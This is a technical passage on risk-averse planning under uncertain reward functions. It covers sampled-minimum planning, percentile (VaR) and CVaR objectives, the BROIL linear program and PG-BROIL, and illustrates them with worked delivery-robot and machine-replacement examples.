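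Any one set of N samples can give an estimate that is far off. The probability that more than a fraction ε of the posterior lies below the sampled minimum is (1 − ε)^N, the chance that all N samples miss the worst ε. With 10 samples, the chance that more than a fifth of the posterior lies below the minimum is 11 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that no more than 5 per cent lies below it, the planner needs 59 samples. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) uses a sampled extreme in this way to bound value at risk at a chosen confidence level. MCMC samples are usually correlated, so a planner needs more of them for the same confidence.

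In the delivery robot's yard, only the tenth reward function penalises the unfamiliar surface. If the robot plans with 10 independent draws, it misses that function 35 per cent of the time and takes the shortcut. Otherwise it takes the detour. It would take the shortcut 59 per cent of the time with 5 draws and 12 per cent of the time with 20.

Drawing more samples changes the agent's objective as well as the accuracy of its estimate. Suppose the prior on the reward for a step on unfamiliar terrain is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worst of 10 draws is −1.54 on average, the worst of 100 is −2.51, and the worst of 1,000 is −3.24. This average keeps falling without limit as the number of samples grows, so the robot becomes more cautious.

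All of this assumes a policy chosen before the samples were drawn. But a planner uses the samples to pick the policy with the highest sampled minimum, and that minimum may be high partly by luck. Scenario theory, which studies optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, limits how misleading this can be. The problem can be written as maximising a number t, subject to the policy's return being at least t under every sampled reward function. A sample supports the solution if removing it would allow a higher t. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains that convex problems like this one have at most as many supporting samples as decision variables.

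Let ζ be the largest possible number of supporting samples. A bound in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2020) then applies: the chance that more than a share ε of the posterior lies below t is at most the chance of fewer than ζ successes in N trials, each with success probability ε. Integrating over ε from 0 to 1 gives

expected share below t ≤ ζ / (N + 1)

A robot that only chooses how often to take each of two routes has two decision variables, the mixing probability and t. With 100 samples, its expected share of the posterior is at most about 2 per cent. If the reward depends on 50 features, the variables are the 50 expected feature totals and t, and the limit rises to 51/101, or about half. The actual share may be much smaller, but 100 samples no longer guarantee a share near 1 per cent.

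### Unfamiliar good things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are bad or good. It would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as lava, since the training environment contained neither and the posterior doesn't distinguish between them. If the prior for a new feature is symmetric about zero, 10 independent samples will include at least one negative weight with probability 1,023/1,024. The planner uses only the lowest weight, so the size of the positive ones makes no difference.

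They expected the main solution to this problem to be asking the designer follow-up questions. The answers can distinguish gold from lava, which no setting of the risk level can do. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the idea by asking a person to choose among several candidate proxies and treating each answer as new evidence.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead asks designers for a separate proxy for each of several training environments. The agent multiplies the likelihoods into one posterior and maximises expected reward under it, without added caution. Hadfield-Menell reports two user studies of this method. In the first, 30 people set reward weights for five grid environments, trying to reproduce a displayed trajectory. Writing a separate proxy for each environment took them less time than writing one for all five, and led to lower regret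 (reward lost relative to the best policy) on 100 new maps. They also rated it easier, at 5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale. A second study, with 60 people and a simulated robot arm, had similar results.

The grid study also includes part of the comparison missing from Lavaland. When people wrote a single proxy for all five environments, maximising expected reward under the IRD posterior gave lower regret than following the proxy literally, so the inference helped even without risk aversion. But the designers had worked with the relevant terrain types during training, so this result is not evidence that maximising expected reward would protect a robot from something entirely new.

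### Asking questions while acting cautiously

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines asking questions with cautious planning, to protect an agent that has to act while it is still learning. The agent collects the environments it meets into a batch. Each question is a small set of candidate reward functions, and the agent selects the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most across the batch. For each environment, a person picks the candidate that produces the best behaviour there. The agent updates its posterior after every answer and carries it over to the next batch.

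Between questions, the agent plans cautiously in one of two ways. It assigns each state either the lowest reward across 10 or 100 sampled weight vectors, or the mean reward minus c times the variance, with c set to 1 or 100.

Liampas tested the method on 12 × 12 grids. With five environments per batch and five questions for each, the agent identified the true reward function after 6 questions, or 30 answers. With ten environments per batch, it needed only one question, or 10 answers. Earlier active inverse reward design, limited to one environment, came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward function. The improvement is smaller, though still considerable, when measured in answers rather than questions. In another test, each batch introduced new features, and the agent needed about 40 answers. The agent already had a weight for each of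 these features, so this did not test features that its reward model could not represent.

The evidence for the cautious planner is weaker. Subtracting the variance with c = 1 gave lower regret and variance than using the sampled minimum. But while the posterior was still wide, this planner chose very safe routes and earned much less true reward than a risk-neutral planner, which maximised the mean. The gap closed only when the agent was almost certain of the reward function, and by then the risk-neutral planner was also performing optimally. The benefit Liampas reports is lower variance across the posterior, which is close to what the planner was built to reduce. The experiments don't measure whether caution prevented any disasters under the true reward function.

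Liampas calls the main flaw "blindness to success", meaning that the agent may ignore its goal and stay in states it considers safe. He adds that with a large enough penalty, it might even choose a harmful action because the harm is certain. Depending on the scale of the rewards, this can happen with c = 1. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 under one sample and 20 under another, while a second state has −10 under both. The first scores 10 − 100 = −90 and the second −10, so the planner prefers the state that is worse under both samples, which cannot happen with the sampled minimum.

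The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function. A person would have to judge each candidate by the behaviour it produces, separately for every environment. When Liampas tried a single answer for a whole batch, the posterior failed to settle on one reward function. Real people also make mistakes about what they want. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses such mistakes in demonstrations, assuming that a reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. The learned reward then performs about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual error from limited data.

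## Guaranteeing a percentile of performance

In Lavaland, the robot's caution depended on how many reward functions it happened to sample. A percentile rule instead sets the level of caution through a confidence level α that someone chooses explicitly. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied this rule in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* because strategies based on estimated model parameters often perform quite differently from what their designers expected.

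### The percentile as a chance constraint

In terms of the occupancy u, the problem is

maximise y
subject to P( u · r ≥ y ) ≥ α

where P is the posterior probability and the agent chooses both y and u, subject to the usual flow constraints. The second line is a chance constraint, meaning a condition that may fail, but only with a limited probability (here 1 − α). For a fixed policy, the largest y that satisfies it is the policy's value at risk (VaR).

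With N equally weighted samples, computing the VaR of one policy only requires sorting its N returns and finding the highest value that at least αN of them equal or exceed. With 100 samples and α = 0.95, this is the sixth lowest return. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that α = 1 gives the worst case and α = 0.5 gives the median. They describe 0.95 as a typical choice that gives a meaningful guarantee without being too conservative.

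### Why the best policy is hard to find

Finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder. Delage and Mannor proved that this is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even when the agent knows the transitions exactly. An algorithm that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

The hard part is deciding which samples to ignore. After that, the agent only has to maximise the lowest return over the remaining samples, which is a linear program. But with 100 samples and α = 0.95, there are about 75 million ways to choose the five to ignore. Integer programming software can use a yes-or-no variable for whether to ignore each sample, and it often, but not always, rules out most combinations early.

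Mixing two good policies can also produce a bad one. In the yard with gravel and turf, suppose now that each surface is fragile with probability 0.08, and that at most one of them is. Either path returns 10 with probability 0.92, so its VaR at α = 0.9 is 10. If the robot tosses a coin between them, its expected return is −15 whenever either surface is fragile. This has probability 0.16, so the VaR of the coin toss is −15. A local search can get stuck at one path or the other, because every mixture of the two has a lower VaR. Ranking these policies by VaR also violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion.

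Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report Chen and Bowling's (2012) finding that such problems become tractable if the rule averages a policy's results across percentiles, with weights that never increase as the results improve. Maximin and CVaR satisfy this condition, but a percentile rule violates it by putting all the weight on one percentile and none on the worse results below it. Where the transitions are uncertain, Behzadian and colleagues approximate the percentile by planning for the worst transition probabilities in a set that contains the true ones with probability at least α. This approximation can be loose. In a four-state example from *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a standard set of this kind guarantees only 0.025 when the actual percentile is about 0.15.

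### The Gaussian case

Delage and Mannor also found an important tractable case. Suppose the posterior over rewards is a multivariate normal distribution with mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's return u · r is a weighted sum of these rewards, so it is also normal, with mean u · r̄ and variance uᵀΣu. Let z be the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.28 at α = 0.9 and 1.64 at α = 0.95. A normal variable exceeds its mean minus z standard deviations with probability α, so the chance constraint holds exactly when

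y ≤ u · r̄ − z √(uᵀΣu)

The agent therefore maximises the right-hand side, which is the mean return minus a penalty for uncertainty. The square root is the length of the vector Σ^½u, which is convex in u, so the whole expression is concave when α is at least 0.5. The problem is then a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

Consider a single choice between two actions with independent normal rewards. Action A has mean 10 and standard deviation 8, while B has mean 7 and standard deviation 2. At α = 0.9, A scores 10 − 1.28 × 8, or about −0.2, and B scores 7 − 1.28 × 2, or about 4.4. An agent that maximises the mean takes A, and one that must commit to a single action under the percentile rule takes B once α exceeds about 0.69. A policy that takes A with probability p scores

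7 + 3p − 1.28 √(64p² + 4(1 − p)²)

This reaches its maximum of 4.8 at p ≈ 0.13. Adding a little of A raises the mean and barely increases the standard deviation, because the two rewards are independent.

The formula depends on the shape of the distribution. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) note in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that it does not hold for distributions in general. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) show in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* that the multiplier z becomes √(α/(1 − α)) if the agent knows only the mean and covariance and wants a guarantee for every distribution that has them. This multiplier is 3 at α = 0.9.

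The delivery robot's posterior is far from normal, since nine reward functions agree and the tenth is very different. At α = 0.9, the three calculations give:

| Route | Mean | Standard deviation | Exact VaR | Normal formula | Any distribution with this mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 15 | 10 | −14.2 | −40 |
| Careful shortcut | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | −1.3 | −9 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

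The shortcut is better under the exact calculation, but the detour is better under both formulas. The last column happens to equal the minimum return of each route. The normal formula gives the wrong percentile, but it leads to the safer choice because the standard deviation reflects the size of the possible damage.

### Losses beyond the quantile

The main criticism of VaR is that it ignores how bad the disregarded outcomes are. At α = 0.9, the robot can disregard one of its ten reward functions. For the shortcut, it disregards the one that includes the damage, so the shortcut scores 10 and the robot chooses it. At α = 0.95, the robot can't disregard any of them, so the shortcut scores −40 and the robot chooses the detour. No value of α makes the robot choose the careful shortcut.

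If the tenth reward function subtracted 5,000 for each step on the unfamiliar surface instead of 5, the shortcut would return −49,990 under it and still score 10 at α = 0.9. A robot that maximised its mean return would take the detour once the penalty exceeded about 5.7 per step. So a rule meant to be cautious can accept a gamble that a risk-neutral agent would refuse. The choice is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed probabilities. If the tenth function's probability were 0.101 instead of 0.1, the robot would take the detour even at α = 0.9.

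The criticism is weak when the posterior is normal, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the distribution beyond the quantile. It matters most when a few candidate reward functions imply very large losses, as they might for an unfamiliar surface or a lava field.

### A guarantee that people can check

The percentile's main advantage is that people can understand and use the result. Behzadian and colleagues argue that y is a high-confidence lower bound on the true return, which helps to avoid unpleasant surprises after deployment. If the bound is too low, whoever is responsible can collect more data or try another approach. For the delivery robot, the guarantee would be that the detour returns at least 4 with 95 per cent probability. Anyone who doubts this can compute the detour's return under each reward function and count how many give at least 4. This checks only the arithmetic,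 and the guarantee will still be wrong if the posterior is wrong.

A second advantage of VaR is that a few extreme samples can't distort its estimate, because it ignores the size of extreme losses. Ruan and colleagues tested this with two actions whose rewards followed a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. The second action was always better, by 5 to 25 per cent of the size of the risk measure being tested. A decision-maker saw 1,000 samples for each action and picked the one with the higher estimated VaR or CVaR. CVaR lies further out in the tail, so the actions differed by more in absolute terms in the CVaR test, but VaR still identified the better action more often. Its advantage was large when the tails were heaviest. The result supports using VaR when samples are scarce, but it doesn't show that a well-estimated VaR is the right thing to maximise.

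### Bounding the loss of a learned policy

Checking a percentile for an existing policy avoids the hard optimisation problem. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) develops such a check for policies learned from demonstrations. Its example is a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed, where the staff would want a bound on the robot's performance before using it. In a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), Brown and Niekum say they chose VaR because it is much more conservative than the expected performance, but less sensitive than the worst case to extreme rewards that may not fit the demonstrations.

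They bound the policy's loss relative to the best achievable return. Multiplying a reward function by a constant would multiply this loss as well, so they require the absolute values of the feature weights to add up to 1. The method has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior by MCMC.
2. For each one, compute the best achievable return and subtract the policy's return.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
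4. Report the loss at position k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉, where z now depends on the desired confidence in the estimate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The last step allows for sampling error. Each sampled loss falls below the true α-quantile with probability α, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1 − α)). Choosing a loss further up the sorted list makes it less likely that the reported loss is below the true quantile. In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran MCMC for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves about 495 samples. For α = 0.95 and 95 per cent confidence, k is 478, so the method reports the 18th largest loss, while a plain estimate of the quantile would use the 25th largest. With only 100 samples and α = 0.99, the formula gives k = 101, which is more than the number of samples.

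The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one. The companion paper bounds the resulting error in the probability by 0.7655/√(Nα(1 − α)), which is about 0.16 for 495 samples at α = 0.95. This bound is loose for a method meant to give 95 per cent confidence, but a computer can easily calculate the exact binomial probabilities instead. Correlation between MCMC samples is harder to remove, though keeping only every twentieth sample reduces it.

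Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, where 30 per cent of moves went sideways. They compared its bound with an earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire (2008). After one demonstration, the new bound at α = 0.95 averaged 0.9372, and the earlier one averaged 142.59. After nine, the averages were 0.1328 and 47.53. The earlier bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.9372. The new bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98 per cent of the grids.

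These ratios overstate the improvement. With γ = 0.9 and one active feature per cell, no policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so a bound of 142.59 is uninformative. Brown and Niekum's own worst-case bound is a more useful comparison. It assumes that the reward depends only on the feature whose expected total differs most between the policy and the demonstrations. The VaR bound was often four times tighter than this one.

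The test conditions also favoured the method, because the true feature weights came from the same uniform distribution that the sampler used as its prior. A separate experiment used a demonstrator who took a random action 20 per cent of the time, and varied the confidence parameter β (c in the paper), which sets how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. With β = 50, they often fell below the true loss. Earlier work had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators. The method calculated the quantile the same way in each case, so the failure at β = 50 came from an overconfident posterior.

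A simulated driving task shows why it matters which reward functions a bound considers. Brown and Niekum recorded 100 steps of a driver who changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They then evaluated three policies, averaging the results over 20 repetitions:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | VaR bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
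| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last, even behind the one that tries to hit cars. The safe policy's preference for the right lane creates the largest difference from the demonstration, and the bound allows for a reward that depends on this difference alone. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because few reward functions that explain the driver's choices would penalise the right lane so heavily.

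The same bound can help improve a policy. In a small grid, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. Brown and Niekum started from the policy that was best under the most likely reward function, which made red only slightly worse. At each step they changed the action in one state, choosing the change that most reduced the VaR of the loss at α = 0.99, and they stopped when no change helped. The final policy avoided the red cells. This kind of search may not find the best policy, as the hardness result suggests, but every step lowers the estimated bound. A robot can also use the bound to decide which demonstrations to request, as in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

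## Balancing expected return against the worst tail: CVaR and linear programming

CVaR, the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior, keeps the explicit confidence level of a percentile rule but also counts the losses that a percentile ignores. In finance it is also called expected shortfall. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) use a portfolio of Japanese shares and options to show how far CVaR can diverge from VaR, the percentile measure. After an adjustment to one holding, the portfolio had a 95 per cent chance of gaining at least a certain amount, so its VaR looked excellent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, it lost almost six times that amount on average.

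### Averaging over part of a sample

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected return given a return no higher than the VaR. This definition goes wrong when the agent's uncertainty is over a short list of reward functions. At α = 0.9 the shortcut's VaR is 10, which is also its highest possible return, so the conditional average is its overall mean of 5. The same happens with the other two routes, so a supposedly cautious robot would rank all three as a risk-neutral one does. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions that agree for continuous distributions but can differ when the distribution has jumps.

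The remedy, which *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* writes out as a formula, is to count only the part of a lump of probability that falls inside the tail. Let q = 1 − α be the tail share. With q = 0.2, half of the shortcut's tail is the tenth reward function, which gives −40, and the other half comes from the nine that give 10, so its CVaR is −15. For any q of at least 0.1, the three routes score:

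- shortcut: 10 − 5/q
- careful shortcut: 6 − 1.5/q
- detour: 4

The robot takes the shortcut when q is above 0.875, the careful shortcut when q is between 0.75 and 0.875, and the detour when q is below 0.75. So under CVaR the robot can choose the careful shortcut, which it never did under a percentile rule, but only for α between 0.125 and 0.25. Brown and colleagues give 0.9 to 1 as the typical range for α in risk-sensitive applications. At α = 0.9 the scores are −40, −9 and 4, the same as the minimum returns, so the robot makes the same choice as under maximin.

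### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, restate them for values where higher is better. Let X and Y be the returns of two policies, which vary over the posterior, and let v be the score that a rule assigns to them:

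- Monotonicity: if X ≥ Y under every reward function, then v(X) ≥ v(Y).
- Translation invariance: v(X + a) = v(X) + a for any constant a.
- Positive homogeneity: v(cX) = c·v(X) for any constant c ≥ 0.
- Superadditivity: v(X + Y) ≥ v(X) + v(Y).

The variance penalty in Liampas's planner violates monotonicity, which is how that planner could prefer a state that was worse under both samples. Translation invariance and homogeneity mean that adding the same bonus under every reward function, or changing the units of reward, doesn't alter the ranking of policies.

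Superadditivity matters most for planning. In finance it means that merging two portfolios never creates extra risk. For an agent, it governs mixtures. If the agent follows one policy with probability p and another otherwise, its return under each reward function is pX + (1 − p)Y, because occupancies mix in the same proportions. Homogeneity and superadditivity together then give

v(pX + (1 − p)Y) ≥ p·v(X) + (1 − p)·v(Y)

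so a mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts. The score is therefore concave in the occupancy, and a search that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck below the best policy.

VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth, superadditivity. In the yard with gravel and turf, where each surface was fragile with probability 0.08 and never both, either path had a VaR of 10 at α = 0.9, while the coin toss between them had a VaR of −15. CVaR ranks the coin toss higher. The worst tenth of either path's outcomes consists of −40 with probability 0.08 and 10 with probability 0.02, which averages −30, while the worst tenth of the coin toss's outcomes are all −15. Partly because VaR lacks superadditivity, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced it with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules for market risk.

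Coherence doesn't single out CVaR, however. The mean and the minimum are coherent too, as is any weighted average of coherent scores.

### CVaR as the answer to a maximisation problem

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the worst share of the posterior first, and that share changes with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids this step. They wrote it for investment losses, and for returns it becomes

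CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) }

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We can think of σ as a target return. The score is the target minus a charge of 1/q for each unit by which the return is expected to fall short of it.

We can see why the maximum is the CVaR by considering a small increase in σ when the distribution is continuous. The first term rises by the same amount, and the penalty subtracted from it rises by that amount times P(X < σ)/q, since only returns below σ fall further short. Raising σ therefore increases the objective until a share q of the posterior lies below it, which happens when σ equals the VaR. The expected shortfall from σ is then q times the gap between σ and the average return in the tail. Dividing this shortfall by q and subtracting the result from σ leaves the tail average, which is the CVaR. *Conditional value-at-risk for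 general loss distributions* later extended the theory to discrete distributions, including posteriors represented by samples.

For the shortcut with q = 0.2, the expression in braces equals 0.5σ − 20 for targets between −40 and 10, and 25 − 4σ above 10. Its maximum is −15, at σ = 10, as before. With q = 0.1, the expression equals −40 for every target between −40 and 10. The CVaR is still correct, but a solver may return any σ in that range, not necessarily the VaR, which here is 10.

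The formula also gives a short proof of superadditivity. One possible target for X + Y is the sum of the best target for X and the best target for Y. At that target, the shortfall of X + Y can't exceed the sum of the two separate shortfalls, because a surplus in one can offset a deficit in the other. The score for X + Y is therefore at least the sum of the two CVaRs, and the best target for X + Y gives a score at least as high.

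Rockafellar and Uryasev's second theorem makes the formula useful for planning because it lets an optimiser choose the policy and σ at the same time. The return is linear in the occupancy u, so the expression is jointly concave in u and σ. The optimiser also doesn't have to decide which samples to ignore, which was the source of Delage and Mannor's hardness result for percentiles.

### The BROIL objective and its linear program

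A rule that maximises CVaR alone ignores returns above the tail. Suppose the robot found a fourth route that returned 9 under the first nine reward functions and 4 under the tenth. At α = 0.9 its CVaR would be 4, the same as the detour's, so the rule would rank the two routes equally. Brown and colleagues add that optimising only for improbable events can make an agent too timid, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

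Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), therefore maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's performance under the unknown reward function. In the simplest version ψ is the return; another version subtracts the return of a demonstrator. The mixing weight λ runs from 0, which gives CVaR alone, to 1, which gives the risk-neutral rule.

With N sampled reward functions r₁, …, r_N and probabilities p₁, …, p_N, the best policy solves a linear program:

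maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) ]

subject to

zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every i

Σₐ (I − γPₐᵀ) uᵃ = p₀ and u ≥ 0

The auxiliary variable zᵢ stands for the shortfall under the i-th reward function. Its two constraints require it to be at least the shortfall and at least zero, and because a larger zᵢ lowers the objective, the solver sets it to the larger of the two. The last line contains the usual flow constraints. (The standard-form program in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the z term, which, as written, would let the solver raise the objective without limit.) Normalising the occupancies within each state gives the policy, although the program does not determine the action in states that the policy never visits.

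For a problem with S states and A actions, the linear program has SA + N + 1 variables. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states on a laptop in about two minutes on average. They compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, but that method dealt with chance events under a known reward function, which is a different and harder calculation.

In the delivery robot's yard at α = 0.9, the combined scores are:

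| Route | Mean | CVaR | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.975 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | −40 | 0.50 | 3.88 | 4.55 |
| Careful shortcut | 4.5 | −9 | 3.15 | 4.16 | 4.37 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The robot switches from the detour to the careful shortcut at λ ≈ 0.963, and then to the shortcut at λ ≈ 0.984. Both values are close to 1 because each switch lowers the CVaR by much more than it raises the mean. Moving from the detour to the careful shortcut raises the mean by 0.5 and lowers the CVaR by 13, so the two balance when λ = 13/13.5. A designer who picked λ = 0.9, thinking it nearly risk-neutral, would get the detour, which is the most cautious route.

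### Replacing machine parts

Brown and colleagues tested the objective on machine replacement, a standard problem in research on robust planning. A factory has many machines with expensive parts. Leaving the parts of an old machine in place may cause damage, at an unknown cost. The model has four states for the stages of ageing, and in each one the agent can replace the parts or do nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, and a machine is equally likely to start in any state.

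There are no demonstrations, so the reward functions come from a prior. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a long upper tail. This cost is low on average in every state, but its tail grows as the machine ages. The cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99, so the tail consisted of the worst 20.

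At λ = 1 the best policy never replaces parts, because waiting is cheaper on average. At λ = 0 it replaces them with some probability in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Between these two values, it replaces parts more often as λ falls. Plotting the mean return against the CVaR for each λ gives an efficient frontier, along which neither can improve without the other getting worse. A small loss of expected return produced a large improvement in CVaR.

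The CVaR improved on the sampled rewards, as expected, since the program maximises it. The experiment also shows how much expected return this improvement sacrifices, which depends on the prior. The experiment uses a prior under which doing nothing does little harm on average but is occasionally ruinous, and this favours giving up some expected return to protect against the worst tail.

### Why the best policy randomises

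Risk-neutral planning always has an optimal deterministic policy. At λ = 1 the tail variables drop out and the program has one flow constraint per state. An optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where there are at most as many non-zero occupancies as constraints, which leaves one action in each state. When λ is below 1, the N shortfall constraints create new corners, and at some of them the policy randomizes between actions.

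Mixing helps because the costs of waiting and of replacing parts come from separate distributions, so a reward function that makes waiting disastrous need not make replacement expensive as well. Doing some of each limits the exposure to both risks, like the coin toss between gravel and turf. However, the exact proportions can depend on very few samples. Counting constraints shows that a corner solution randomising in two of the machine's states needs only three sampled reward functions with returns equal to σ, and those samples help to determine the replacement probabilities.

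Whether randomising reduces risk in practice depends on how often the policy runs. A factory with many machines that replaces parts with probability 0.3 will replace them in about 30 per cent of the machines, so its average cost will be close to the expected cost under whichever reward function is true. A robot that tosses one coin to choose its path for a single trip gets no such averaging. If we include the coin's outcome in the return distribution, a return of −40 has probability 0.08 and the CVaR is −30, the same as for either path alone.

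*"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* studies when a random decision can reduce risk. With known probabilities, it finds that deterministic decisions are optimal if the risk measure is mixture-quasiconcave, which roughly means that a lottery between two gambles is never better than the better gamble. CVaR has this property when it is applied to the final outcome, including the randomness of the agent's decision. BROIL can still favor random decisions because it averages over that randomness before computing the CVaR. This is reasonable for the factory, but for the single trip it counts a reduction in risk that the robot doesn't get.

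### The reviewers' objections

The four published reviews of the paper by Brown and colleagues were mostly favourable, but one reviewer was unconvinced that CVaR is the best way to make caution adjustable. Coherence alone doesn't justify choosing CVaR, since many other risk measures are coherent. A better argument is that CVaR can be optimised with a linear program, but that is an argument from convenience, and Brown and colleagues note that other convex measures, such as entropic risk, also lead to tractable problems.

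Two reviewers asked what happens when the distribution over rewards is wrong. The paper has no experiment on this and only refers to Bayesian techniques for dealing with poor priors. CVaR offers some protection, because at α = 0.9 it can weight a reward function at up to ten times its stated probability. If the robot's posterior gave the tenth reward function a probability of 0.01 when 0.1 was right, the CVaRs of the three routes would be 5, 4.5 and 4. These are their mean returns under the correct posterior, so the robot would be as cautious as a risk-neutral robot with that posterior. If the tenth reward function were missing from the samples, no choice of α or λ would make the robot account for it.

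The linear program only needs the return to be linear in the occupancy, which it is for any reward function over a finite set of states and actions. A further objection, that the method depends on rewards being linear in known features and that this is rare in real applications, is therefore mostly a misunderstanding.

Sampling error is a more serious worry. One reviewer asked how errors in the MCMC samples affect the policy, and the paper has no direct answer. Rockafellar and Uryasev offer a partial one. They tested a portfolio of three investments with normally distributed returns, for which they knew the correct solution. At a confidence level of 0.99, they solved the problem with five sample sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 ordinary random draws. Four of the five runs understated the tail loss, and the run with 1,000 draws understated it by 5 per cent. We should expect understatement when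 an optimiser picks the portfolio that looks best on the same draws used to estimate its loss.

The portfolios varied more than the estimates of tail loss. With 3,000 draws, the program put 62 per cent of the money in large American companies, when the correct share was 45 per cent, but its estimate of the tail loss was only 3 per cent off. Many portfolios near the optimum have almost the same risk, so the wrong mix added little risk. Errors matter more in the machine problem because its costs have longer tails than a normal distribution.

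All four reviewers wanted larger or more realistic tests, or a clearer idea of the method's limits. One pointed out that using a separate variable for every state and action becomes unmanageable in a large state space, and asked whether the method could work with a parametrised policy, such as a neural network. A robot that sees through a camera has far too many possible states to list, so faster solvers don't remove this limit. Brown and colleagues suggested policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, as one possible approach.

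## Training policies for tail performance by policy gradient

Javed and colleagues developed PG-BROIL, which optimises the BROIL objective by policy gradient instead of a linear program. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ. The agent runs the policy, uses the recorded runs to estimate how a small change in θ would affect the objective, and changes θ in the direction that improves it. States and actions can be continuous, and the agent doesn't need the transition probabilities, which the linear program requires.

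The BROIL objective is concave in the occupancy u but generally not in the policy parameters θ, so gradient search can stop at a policy that isn't the best one.

### One iteration

For a single reward function r, policy gradient methods use the formula

∇ρ(π, r) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ; r) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The advantage A(s, a; r) is the difference between the expected return after taking action a in state s and the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. Following this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. PG-BROIL replaces the single advantage with a weighted sum of the advantages under all N sampled reward functions. One iteration has five steps:

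1. Run the current policy and record a set of trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under each reward function rᵢ, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return vᵢ.
3. Find the target σ that maximises Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR. As a function of σ, the expression consists of straight segments that meet at the returns vᵢ, so the agent only has to try those N values.
4. Give each recorded action the weight w = Σᵢ pᵢ A(s, a; rᵢ) [λ + 1(vᵢ ≤ σ)(1 − λ)/(1 − α)], where 1(vᵢ ≤ σ) equals 1 if the return is in the tail and 0 otherwise.
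5. Update θ to make actions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

At λ = 1 the term in square brackets equals 1, and the agent trains on the mean reward function. At λ = 0 it trains only on the reward functions under which its current policy does badly. In most of their experiments, Javed and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last step, a standard algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy.

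### A weighting by hand

Suppose the delivery robot's current policy takes the shortcut half the time and the detour otherwise, with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Its return is 7 under nine reward functions and −18 under the tenth. The robot tries both returns as σ, and each gives a CVaR of −18. If it picks σ = −18, only the tenth reward function is in the tail. That function gets a weight of 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5/0.1) = 0.55, and the other nine get 0.05 each, or 0.45 in total.

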